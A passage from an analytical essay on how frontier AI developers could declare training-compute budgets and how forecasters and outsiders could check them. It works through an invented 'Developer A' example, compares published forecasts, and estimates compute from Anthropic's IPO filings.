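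Fist and colleagues lean towards publication. They argue that most frontier companies in the US and China probably understand the industry's technical trends already, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. This argument is more convincing for general trends than for one company's near-term plans. They would also share some information only with the government, as would the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026. Under that bill, developers would publish their safety frameworks but report confidentially to the Department of Commerce on the risks of using their models internally.

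A government can sometimes check a declared figure that the public cannot. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies renting out chips could probably identify a large training run and measure its compute from billing and basic technical data, without seeing the customer's code. If Developer A tells the government which company it rents from, officials know where to request that data. Competitors still could not check the figure, so a filing with the US government would not reassure a Chinese developer.

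### What a rival can learn

A compute total gives a rival some idea of the size of the model. A well-known rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens for each parameter, which turns the formula for pre-training compute, C ≈ 6 × P × D, into

C ≈ 6 × P × 20P = 120P².

If a rival sees only the total of 5.1×10^27 and treats it all as pre-training, it will estimate a model of about 6.5 trillion parameters. If Developer A also publishes its pre-training figure of 3.0×10^27, the estimate falls to 5 trillion, which is correct. This method can still fail, because many developers use far more data than the rule suggests. At 60 tokens per parameter, the same pre-training compute would mean only 2.9 trillion parameters. If Developer A also publishes the number of tokens, the rival can calculate the parameter count by division.

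The total may also reveal timing. Competitors who have worked out that Developer A has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents can calculate that the project will last about 100 days, even if the company leaves out the end date. Belfield warns that competitors could change their own release plans in response. They could also estimate that the project's 3.6 billion chip-hours would cost $7.2 billion, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

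Publishing a range does little to hide the model's size, because the estimated size changes only with the square root of compute. Developer A's range of 4.3 to 5.9×10^27 would move a rival's estimate by only about 8% in either direction. To leave the rival unsure by a factor of two each way, the company would have to declare a range from about 1.3 to 20×10^27, which would be too wide to be useful to anyone else. Withholding the breakdown and the token count is more effective, but it prevents outsiders from recalculating the total under another counting rule or seeing whether an overrun came from pre-training or from something else.

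Delaying publication protects the timing of a training run better. Developer A could file its declaration with the government in January and publish it after the run, although officials outside that government would then lose their advance warning and competitors would have to plan without the figure. To show that it had not changed the document in the meantime, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash in January, a short string of characters that anyone can recalculate from the document once it is public. The document would need to contain some random text, because otherwise a rival could discover the figure early by trying likely values until one produced the same string. The hash would not show that the declaration was true.

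### Daily publication

One online proposal goes much further and would require each frontier developer to publish an audited total of its compute roughly every day, with a sensible breakdown, covering both training and the running of finished models. Its author compares this to the cash-flow figures that public companies already release, and reasons that developers racing towards human-level AI watch one another closely, so if one suddenly used far more compute, the others would notice and raise the alarm.

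Daily totals would make it harder to leave a project out, since they cover everything the company's chips do. They would also reveal much more than a declaration would. Developer A's project would normally add about 5.1×10^25 FLOP a day. Rivals would see from a sudden drop that something had broken, and from a change in the breakdown when pre-training had ended. Outsiders would learn of a large run only after it had begun, because the figures describe compute already used. The author expects auditing to be cheap, which seems optimistic because somebody would have to sort each day's work into categories, and developers already disagree about what counts as training.

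### Revising the figure

Plans change during a 100-day project, so the declaration needs a rule for updates. The EU code is a useful example. It requires developers to update their documentation when the facts change and to keep earlier versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. Its documentation form has spaces for a version number and a date.

When a developer revises its budget, the old figure matters as much as the new one. Suppose that on day 60 Developer A decides to train for 140 days instead of 100. It has used about 3.1×10^27 FLOP and now expects to use 7.2×10^27 in total. If it replaces the old figure on its website, later readers will think it planned to use 7.2×10^27 from the start. If it keeps both versions and gives the reason for the change, readers can see that it chose to train for longer and did not misjudge its utilisation.

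A developer could also abuse revisions by publishing an accurate figure the day before the project ends. To limit this, the developer should publish any revision within 14 days of deciding on the change and state how much compute it has already used. Readers should still compare the developer's final report with both the first and last versions of the declaration.

### A declaration for Developer A

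No developer seems to have published a declaration of this kind, so the example below is invented, as is Developer A. The company publishes one version of its declaration and files a fuller one with its government on the same day.

| Item | Public version | Added for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 1, 18 January 2027 | – |
| Project | One new general-purpose model; training after the project ends needs a new declaration | Other projects planned for the same period |
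| Declared budget | 5.1×10^27 FLOP | Pre-training 3.0, reinforcement learning 1.2, synthetic data 0.9 |
| Range | 4.3–5.9×10^27 FLOP, with 80% probability | 90–110 days at 35–45% utilisation |
| Counting rule | European Commission guidelines of July 2025; abandoned versions and small experiments excluded; no teacher model | Expected use on excluded work: 0.6 and 1.8 |
| Method | Chips × time × speed × utilisation, for 16-bit numbers; repeated computation excluded | Number of chips of each type |
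| Dates | Starts 1 February 2027, ends in May | Expected end 11 May; earliest 1 May, latest 21 May |
| Data | Mostly text, code and images; no databases of biological sequences | 100 trillion tokens |
| Sites | Two US sites of 500 MW to 1 GW each, one owned and one rented | Addresses and the name of the cloud company |
| Revisions | New version within 14 days if the expected total leaves the range, with the reason and compute used so far; earlier versions stay online | Revised breakdown |
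| Final report | Within 30 days of the end, under the same counting rule | Compute used in each category |

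## Preparing a shared forecast before the declaration arrives

Developer A will publish a budget of 5.1×10^27 FLOP on 18 January 2027. Whether that is a lot depends on how fast one thinks training compute grows, and the literature offers several rates. The largest run known in mid-2025 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. If compute grows by a factor of 4.7 a year for the next 18 months, the largest run will reach 5.1×10^27 FLOP, and the budget will look normal. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, uses a doubling time of seven months, which gives 3.0×10^27 and makes the budget look alarming. Both rates are defensible, so someone who wants a particular verdict can pick the rate that produces it, and once the declaration is out, nobody can show that they chose theirs on its merits. Anyone who means to judge the budget should therefore publish a forecast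 before seeing it.

Nobody seems to publish such forecasts for individual developers yet. The closest are two forecasts of how many large models the industry will produce, which raise most of the same difficulties.

### What makes a forecast shared

A forecast is shared if Developer A, its competitors and its regulator all accept it as the standard before they know how the comparison will turn out. They are unlikely to accept it unless they can see the data and assumptions, change any of them and rerun the calculation. They also need more than one forecaster, since a single group's judgement can sway the result, and a way to check later which forecasters were accurate.

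The forecast must also follow the same counting rule as the declaration. Most forecasts rely on the databases of Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind published models and generally counts the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) treats generating synthetic data as work done before that run. Under that rule, Developer A's figure would be 4.2×10^27 instead of 5.1×10^27, because 0.9×10^27 is for synthetic data. Forecasters can compare their result with 4.2×10^27, if the company publishes its breakdown, or add an allowance for synthetic data and state its size.

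### From total compute to the largest run

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will pass various training-compute thresholds. This requires forecasting the size of each year's largest training run, which is similar to the forecast needed to assess Developer A's declaration.

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute the world uses for AI and estimate its growth by averaging two rates. Training compute in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. An earlier forecast by Dean has total AI compute growing only 3.4-fold a year, because the number of chips grows 1.35-fold, their efficiency 1.65-fold and the share of them used for AI 1.5-fold. Kumar and Manning give the lower rate three times as much weight as the higher one, which yields growth of 4.1-fold a year. They acknowledge that this weighting is subjective.

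Kumar and Manning then assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other uses. Estimates of the training share vary widely. They mention an Epoch AI model in which the share is 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028.

The next step is to estimate the largest run's share of all training compute. GPT-3 used 46% of the recorded total in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning use a range of 5% to 50%, centred on about 16% for future years. At most two developers could train at the largest scale if each run used 50% of the total, and at most twenty if each used 5%.

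These steps give a rough figure for 2027. Released models used 1.35×10^26 FLOP in 2023, and four years of growth at 4.1 times a year raise that to 3.8×10^28. If training's share of all compute falls from 40% to 30% over the same period, the total is 2.9×10^28. A run that took 16% of that total would use about 4.5×10^27 FLOP. The estimate varies tenfold with the assumed share, from 1.4×10^27 at 5% to 1.4×10^28 at 50%.

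The forecast doesn't depend on run length, because it calculates the run's compute as a share of the year's total, but run length helps check whether the result is feasible. A developer would need 1.3 million H100-equivalents to perform 4.5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre at 1.5 million, so the run is physically possible.

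Kumar and Manning run the model 1,000 times, drawing the growth rate, the largest run's share and the division among smaller models at random each time. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results form a 90% interval. This interval covers only uncertainty about those inputs, not a change in how companies train models or the many models missing from the database because they were too obscure to qualify.

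### Two forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with an interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) appeared a month later and works in the opposite direction, starting with a forecast of the largest run. It multiplies the money invested in the run's chips, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. In the median scenario, these grow about 3-fold, 1.3-fold and 1.13-fold a year, so the largest run grows about 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold growth that Epoch AI uses for training compute. Epoch AI then distributes smaller models below the largest run in roughly the pattern of past years. The paper seems to give its totals for the start of each year, so the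 table compares them with Kumar and Manning's totals for the end of the previous year.

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 |

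The forecasts are close for 2026, but by the end of 2027 Epoch AI's median is almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. Epoch AI's own forecast is also very uncertain, ranging for the end of 2026 from about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP in its "conservative" scenario to about 80 in its "aggressive" one.

One of Epoch AI's checks would be worth copying in any shared forecast. Epoch AI added up the electricity that all its predicted models would need in 2030 and found the total unreasonably high. So it lowered the assumed cost of that year's largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion.

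Later counts offer only a limited test of the forecasts. Epoch AI has listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, up to about mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. Eight of the 33 have no compute estimate and are listed because of their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch AI had found 24 by the end of 2024, so the same pace would have brought the total to about 42 by the end of 2025, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 45. The evidence above 10^26 FLOP is much thinner. Only two listed models are in that range, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative enough that the model may belong below that threshold. To match the forecasts, between five and eight more had to appear in the second half of 2025.

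Kumar and Manning's most useful result for Developer A is their forecast of how many models will exceed 10^27 FLOP, with a median of two by the end of 2026 and ten by the end of 2027. A project of 5.1×10^27 FLOP would be large but not unique among those models. Neither forecast is broken down by developer, so a benchmark for a single developer needs a further calculation.

### The forecast for Developer A

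The simplest method is to extend the trend in past runs. Epoch AI puts the largest known run of mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Eighteen months of that growth gives

5×10^26 × 5^1.5 ≈ 5.6×10^27 FLOP,

which is about 10% more than Developer A will declare. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

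| Growth per year | Forecast for early 2027 (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.6 |
| 4-fold | 4.0 |
| 5-fold | 5.6 |
| 6-fold | 7.3 |
| 7-fold | 9.3 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 4 to 6, describes uncertainty about the average trend. Individual runs fall well above or below that trend, so the interval for a single developer has to be wider.

Growth might well be slower than fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. The trend reaches that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth falls to about 3.6-fold, and 18 months at that rate would give 3.4×10^27. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is also growing only 2.5-fold a year,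 so the largest developers would need a growing share of the world's chips to sustain faster growth.

Other considerations suggest a higher forecast. Training Grok-3 had already taken about 4.6×10^26 FLOP by February 2025, and fivefold annual growth from there gives more than 9×10^27 by early 2027. The trend calculation also mixes release and start dates, since Grok 4 came out in mid-2025 and Developer A starts work in early 2027. If Developer A released its model in July 2027, two years after Grok 4, the trend would give 1.25×10^28. Forecasters should agree on the starting model and the type of date in advance, because either choice can matter more than the growth rate.

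A second calculation can start from a company's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer of that size would have 6.8 million a year later, enough for 8.6×10^28 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. If half the developer's compute goes to research and development, that share would leave 4.1×10^27 FLOP for all the year's final runs. The 22.6% they found at MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, would leave 9.7×10^27. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of the operations is probably higher.

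Suppose a panel of forecasters weighs all this and publishes its forecast on 4 January 2027, two weeks before the declaration. The panel treats Developer A as a typical frontier company, not necessarily the one with the largest run. Its central forecast is 5.6×10^27 FLOP, and it gives an 80% probability to the range from 2.6×10^27 to 9.3×10^27 FLOP, the results for threefold and sevenfold growth. Another panel could reasonably choose a different range. An old forecast would be a poor substitute because it could be far too low. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP and came out in March 2023. Doubling that every seven months would give roughly 2×10^27 FLOP for early 2027, and Developer A's budget would look two and a half times too high.

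### How GPT-5 left the trend

A panel forecasting GPT-5's training compute in early 2025 would probably have been badly wrong. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training compute, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Even a forecast based on fivefold annual growth would have put GPT-5 at 2.2 times GPT-4.5's compute.

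Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for "reasoning" models that made later training far more productive, so a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training to match a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and data, and it faced competitive pressure to release a model soon.

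If OpenAI had truthfully declared a training-compute budget for GPT-5, the figure would have been far below a trend forecast, and competitors might have concluded that OpenAI was hiding a larger run. A declaration that also counted experiments might have shown an increase over GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

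Epoch AI expected the departure to be temporary because later training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the total budget. Further gains would then require much more compute again. But forecasters could not have known in early 2025 what OpenAI would choose, and they should leave room for similar surprises. The panel's range gives Developer A a 10% chance of using less than 2.6×10^27 FLOP, which is a small allowance given what happened with GPT-5.

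### Scoring the forecasters

Epoch AI tested its method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting how many new models would pass four thresholds in 2024. Its predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against past counts, and all those for 2020 to 2023 fell inside their 90% intervals. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but they built the model with data from 2017 to 2023, so it had already been fitted to the years it was tested on, which cannot happen with a forecast published in advance.

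Counting how often the true figure falls inside the interval is not enough, because a forecaster could always succeed by making the interval enormous. A standard scoring rule adds a penalty for width to a penalty for missing. For compute it makes sense to measure both in powers of ten. With an 80% interval from L to U and a true value x above U, the score is

log10(U/L) + 10 × log10(x/U),

and lower scores are better. The second term is zero if x is inside the interval, and becomes 10 × log10(L/x) if x is below L. The multiplier would be 20 for a 90% interval.

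Suppose one forecaster gives Developer A a range of 4.5 to 7×10^27 and another gives 1 to 20×10^27. Lower scores are better. If the project uses 5.1×10^27, the narrow forecast scores 0.19 and the wide one scores 1.30. If it uses 8×10^27, the narrow forecast misses but still scores better than the wide one, at 0.77. If it uses 10×10^27, the narrow forecast scores 1.74, which is worse than the wide one's 1.30. The rule rewards forecasters for being precise, but only as far as their knowledge justifies.

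The panel should score its forecasts against an audited value or, if there is no audit, an outside estimate. If it used Developer A's own report, a false report could make a good forecast look bad. Telling skill from luck would also take a long time, because only a handful of companies train models at this scale. Over ten projects, even a forecaster whose 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated has about a 12% chance that six or fewer will contain the true value. The panel should therefore score forecasts for all of these companies and keep the forecasts for each project online after the result is in.

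### Who should forecast, and who might copy whom

Epoch AI is an obvious candidate because it already has the data, an interactive forecasting tool and a record of past predictions. In September 2026 it also introduced data on compute use at five leading companies, according to its *Leading AI companies*. But Epoch AI would then supply the evidence, make the forecast and provide the counts for scoring it. Adding other forecasters helps less if they use the same database. Kumar and Manning took their historical data from Epoch AI, so the similarity of the two forecasts for 2026 is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

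A government could draw on confidential filings, but competitors abroad would have little reason to trust its forecast. Developers' own staff know the most, but they also have the most to gain from a forecast that suits them. It might be better for one organisation to maintain the data, at least three others to forecast separately, and another to score the forecasts. The forecasters should submit their figures before discussing them, because otherwise later figures will tend to move towards earlier ones.

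Forecasters may also rely on what developers say about themselves. Epoch AI used companies' announced building plans in its scenarios, and it estimates OpenAI's computing power from electricity figures that OpenAI disclosed. Such evidence is too useful to ignore. But if Developer A announces in November that it will train on 1.5 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, a forecaster who uses those figures will get 5.2×10^27 FLOP, and the company's declaration in January will appear to confirm the forecast even though both numbers came from the company. The panel could publish one forecast that uses companies' statements about their plans and another that leaves them out.

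The opposite danger is that Developer A reads the forecast and declares 5.6×10^27 because nobody will question it. As a precaution, the company could deposit a cryptographic hash of its declaration before the panel publishes the forecast. This only partly works, because the company can use the panel's open method to calculate the likely forecast in advance. If the forecasters kept the method secret, they would lose the trust that a shared forecast depends on.

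Verifiers can also look at several declarations together. Developers have different chips, schedules and research strategies, so their budgets should scatter around the forecasts. If five companies all declare budgets within 5% of the panel's central figures, verifiers could reasonably ask each of them for the chip counts and dates behind its budget, even though every declaration is well inside its forecast interval.

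## Estimating a developer's compute from published evidence

Once Developer A has published its budget, a reader can compare the declared 5.1×10^27 FLOP with the panel's forecast of 5.6×10^27. An outside estimate is a third figure, which someone calculates from evidence about this particular company without seeing its records. The evidence might be a research paper, financial accounts, a supply contract, a building permit or a satellite image.

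### Four formulas

An outsider can use the developer's own two formulas, with guesses in place of records, or start from the money or electricity used. In the table, C is training compute in FLOP. As before, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is their maximum speed and U is their utilisation.

| Starting point | Formula | Further inputs | Plausible error for a closed model |
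|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | C ≈ 6 × P × D | Parameters P, training tokens D | Factor of 2.7 for pre-training; misses everything else |
| Chips | C = N × L × H × U | None | About 40% |
| Spending | C = (S / p) × 3,600 × H × U | Spending S, price p of a chip-hour | Factor of 2, if the purpose of the spending is known |
| Site power | C = (W / w) × L × H × U | Site power W, power per chip w | Factor of 1.6, if the whole site works on one project |

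Nobody can measure these errors properly, because the true figures for closed models are secret. The errors in the table come from ranges of inputs that seem reasonable.

If an outsider knows the parameter count and the token count each to within a factor of two, and the two errors are independent, the product of the two counts is accurate to within a factor of about 2.7. Developer A's pre-training takes 3.0×10^27 FLOP, so the estimate would fall between 1.1×10^27 and 8.0×10^27. Even exact inputs would give only 3.0×10^27, well short of the declared 5.1×10^27, because the formula leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

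Estimating compute from the number of chips is better if the company has announced a cluster and said what it is for. Errors of 20% in the number of chips, 25% in utilisation and 20% in duration give a combined error of about 38%. This is consistent with Erben and colleagues' comparison, in which the first two methods differed by an average factor of 1.4, although they used models whose details were known well enough to try both.

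The spending formula divides the money spent by the price of a chip-hour to get chip-hours, then follows the same steps as the second formula. Developer A's project costs $7.2 billion at $2 per chip-hour, so an outsider who learned the cost and assumed the right price would calculate 3.6 billion chip-hours and arrive at the declared compute total. If the outsider assumed a price of $4, both results would be half as large.

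### What developers withhold

The leading developers now seldom publish parameter counts, token counts, or the number of chips, duration and utilisation of a particular training run. Outsiders can guess at a model's size from its price and how fast it produces text, but a developer can also lower the price by accepting a smaller profit, or increase the speed by using faster chips.

Epoch AI publishes such estimates where it finds enough evidence. It seems to have published none for the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026. Its evidence was thin even for 2025, as its speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 shows. Product names can also be misleading. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are two variants of one underlying model, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).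 Adding separate estimates for the two would count most of the training twice.

With so little known about individual models, outsiders have increasingly turned to what a company owns, rents and spends.

### What a building can show

A data centre large enough for frontier training is hard to hide. Satellite images show the halls, the substation and the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the site can handle. Permits often state how many generators or gas turbines a company wants to install, and utility filings may give the size of a grid connection. Epoch AI uses this kind of evidence to track the largest sites.

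Dividing the power reading by the power each chip needs then gives the number of chips. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. Suppose Developer A has the mixture described earlier, 500,000 H100s and 400,000 newer chips that are 2.5 times as fast, and that each newer chip needs 2 kilowatts. Its two sites then need 1.5 gigawatts. An outsider who reads the power correctly but doesn't know the mixture could assume that all the chips are H100s, which gives 1.07 million H100-equivalents, or that all are the newer kind, which gives 1.88 million. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, these come to 3.7×10^27 and 6.4×10^27 FLOP. A sensible estimate would be about 4.8×10^27 FLOP. Allowing for errors in the power reading, utilisation and duration widens the range to about 3.0×10^27 to 7.7×10^27 FLOP.

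The 100 days in that estimate come from Developer A's declaration, which says when the project starts and roughly when it ends. The estimate also assumes that every chip is used for the project. A hall of chips training a model looks the same from above as one answering customers' questions. Hourly electricity data would show whether the chips were in use, but not what they were used for.

Capacity therefore sets an upper limit on the compute Developer A can use. At 40% utilisation, 1.5 million H100-equivalents can perform about 1.9×10^28 FLOP in a year, and better scheduling would not raise that total by much. The declared project needs 27% of it. Capacity alone does not reveal whether Developer A uses the rest to serve customers or to train two more models of the same size without declaring them.

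The ceiling holds only for the sites somebody has found and correctly assigned to the company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, among others. Several of those providers have other customers. Permits can lead to overestimates because some of the buildings they cover never open. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, relays reports that roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States face delay or cancellation. An image of running cooling fans is therefore much better evidence of a company's existing capacity than a permit, which is good evidence of the capacity it hopes to have.

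### Anthropic's filing

The public now has better evidence than photographs for one developer, Anthropic, which filed a registration statement (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. Companies use this form to describe their finances to investors before first selling shares to the public.

Anthropic's IPO filing reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). It also reports a cost of revenue of $2.38 billion, which Tom's Hardware describes as the cost of running Claude for paying customers.

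The amount left for training does not come from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, and subtracts both amounts from the total:

$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion.

The outlet describes $5.93 billion as the least that Anthropic could have spent on training, research and its own internal use of Claude. If free access cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion. According to its headline, the filing shows that most of the compute goes to research and development. That is a fair inference, since even the lower figure is 66% of the total. But a journalist calculated that figure by subtraction, and it includes Anthropic's staff using Claude for their daily work.

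The filing gives no further breakdown. Anthropic says it runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware found no explanation of how the company divides them between training, research and serving, no gigawatt figures, and no percentages for the different kinds of chip. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) adds that the filing omits how many tokens the models processed for customers and how much of the contracted capacity is delivered or in use. Token volumes would be particularly useful, because anyone with a reasonable guess at the size of the models could use them to estimate the compute used for serving and check it against the $2.38 billion.

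Of the four formulas, then, only the one based on spending can start from the filing.

### Converting dollars into operations

At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, $5.93 billion buys 2.97 billion hours. An H100 working at 40% of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second performs 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the total is

2.97×10^9 × 1.44×10^18 ≈ 4.3×10^27 FLOP.

This total covers six months of training, failed experiments, small tests, synthetic data and internal use of Claude. It is less than Developer A declares for a single 100-day project.

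The price is the weakest input, and it changes the answer in direct proportion:

| Price per H100-hour | Training, research and internal use, $5.93 billion (10^27 FLOP) | All compute, $8.95 billion (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 8.5 | 12.9 |
| $1.50 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| $2.00 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| $3.00 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| $4.00 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The price used in this estimate could be too low or too high. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that the price of renting chips on demand has kept rising, even for Hopper chips such as the H100, which are almost two generations old. However, Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, in enormous quantities, and much of it is on Google's and Amazon's own chips, which may cost less per operation. No public source gives the average price Anthropic pays.

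Utilisation is also likely to be below 40% for small experiments and generating text. At 30%, the central figure falls to 3.2×10^27. Some of the money must also have gone on storage, networks and other infrastructure.

Estimating a single model's compute from this total requires a proportion taken from other companies. Denain and Wu's estimates, used earlier for the forecast, put final training runs at 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and 22.6% at MiniMax. If Anthropic lies between the two, its final runs in the first half of 2026 took 4 to 10×10^26 FLOP in total. For the first half of 2025, Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on training, research and internal use. The same method then gives 0.8 to 2×10^26 FLOP, which roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, released that May. The agreement is encouraging, but Anthropic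 probably did part of that model's training in 2024, and the range is wide enough to fit many other estimates.

### What the amendments changed

A registration statement goes through several versions before the shares are sold, so anyone using one should look for the latest. Anthropic filed its first amendment on 2 November, a second with a price range for the shares on 10 November, and a third on 17 November. It set the final price the next day, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

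The first amendment matters most for estimating compute because it added third-quarter figures. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, more than in the entire first half. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives $18.808 billion for the nine months to September. The difference is about $8.9 billion for January to June, so the amendment does not seem to have changed the earlier first-half figure.

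Anthropic's computing may not have grown as fast as its bill. The amendment attributes the quarter's operating loss partly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If every chip cost $2 an hour, the quarter's spending would buy 7.1×10^27 FLOP for all uses. If the short-term chips cost $4 an hour and the rest cost $2, it would buy only 5.3×10^27. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future, so assuming a fixed price will become less accurate each quarter.

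The first half's split between serving and other uses may not hold for the third quarter either. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its contracted capacity, and some of that demand comes from customers. Applying the 66% share to all nine months would give $12.5 billion for training, research and internal use, but that could easily be too high.

An accounting change will make the spending formula harder to use. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services and recorded their cost as the capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it is now leasing more equipment directly, including about $161 billion in five-year leases from Broadcom, and that accountants treat these leases more like investments. Dividing the reported expense by a rental price will then mix two kinds of cost.

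The filing also includes information about the coming year, which is more useful for judging a declared budget than last spring's spending. In the October version, Anthropic left the total of its purchase commitments and leases blank. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got about $782–807 billion, and MarketWatch got up to $807 billion. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft. Anthropic then gave its own total, about $895.4 billion, in the first amendment and raised it to $900.9 billion in the next. The journalists' totals were 10% to 13% below the first official one, partly because the filing mentioned deals that it didn't describe and partly because Anthropic kept signing new ones. In one week, its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

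Observer reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would pay for about 5×10^28 FLOP across all uses, or ten projects like Developer A's. The SpaceXAI contract alone comes to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which would rent 2.1 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour or 1.4 million at $3. A frontier company could therefore rent the chips for Developer A's project from one supplier. However, either party can end the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027, and Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. Commitments therefore show how much capacity a company has arranged, but not how much it later uses.

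### A rival's memo

The missing gigawatt figures appeared in an OpenAI memo that Bloomberg obtained in 2026 and Tangermann describes. OpenAI wrote that it was planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030, whereas Anthropic was planning for seven to eight by the end of 2027. OpenAI called its own growth "materially ahead and widening". Tangermann also reports, apparently from the same memo, that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4.

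OpenAI knows its own capacity but has to infer Anthropic's from suppliers, landlords, public announcements and gossip, much as any outsider would. It wrote the memo to show that it was winning, so it had a reason to measure its own capacity more generously than Anthropic's. "Capacity" can also mean power that is contracted, connected or feeding chips, and OpenAI could have used a different meaning for each company. In the part of its reply to Bloomberg that Tangermann quotes, Anthropic described a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" and neither confirmed nor denied the numbers.

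Anthropic's accounts now allow a rough test. Strauss and O'Reilly report that its compute costs rose 64% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. The two quarters cost $8.945 billion, so the first cost about $3.4 billion, or nearly $1.6 million an hour. If 1.4 gigawatts were running at the start of the year, they would have powered about 1.0 million H100-equivalents at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 1.75 million at the 0.8 kilowatts that newer chips use per H100-equivalent. Anthropic would then have paid about $1.57 per H100-equivalent hour in the first case and $0.90 in the second.

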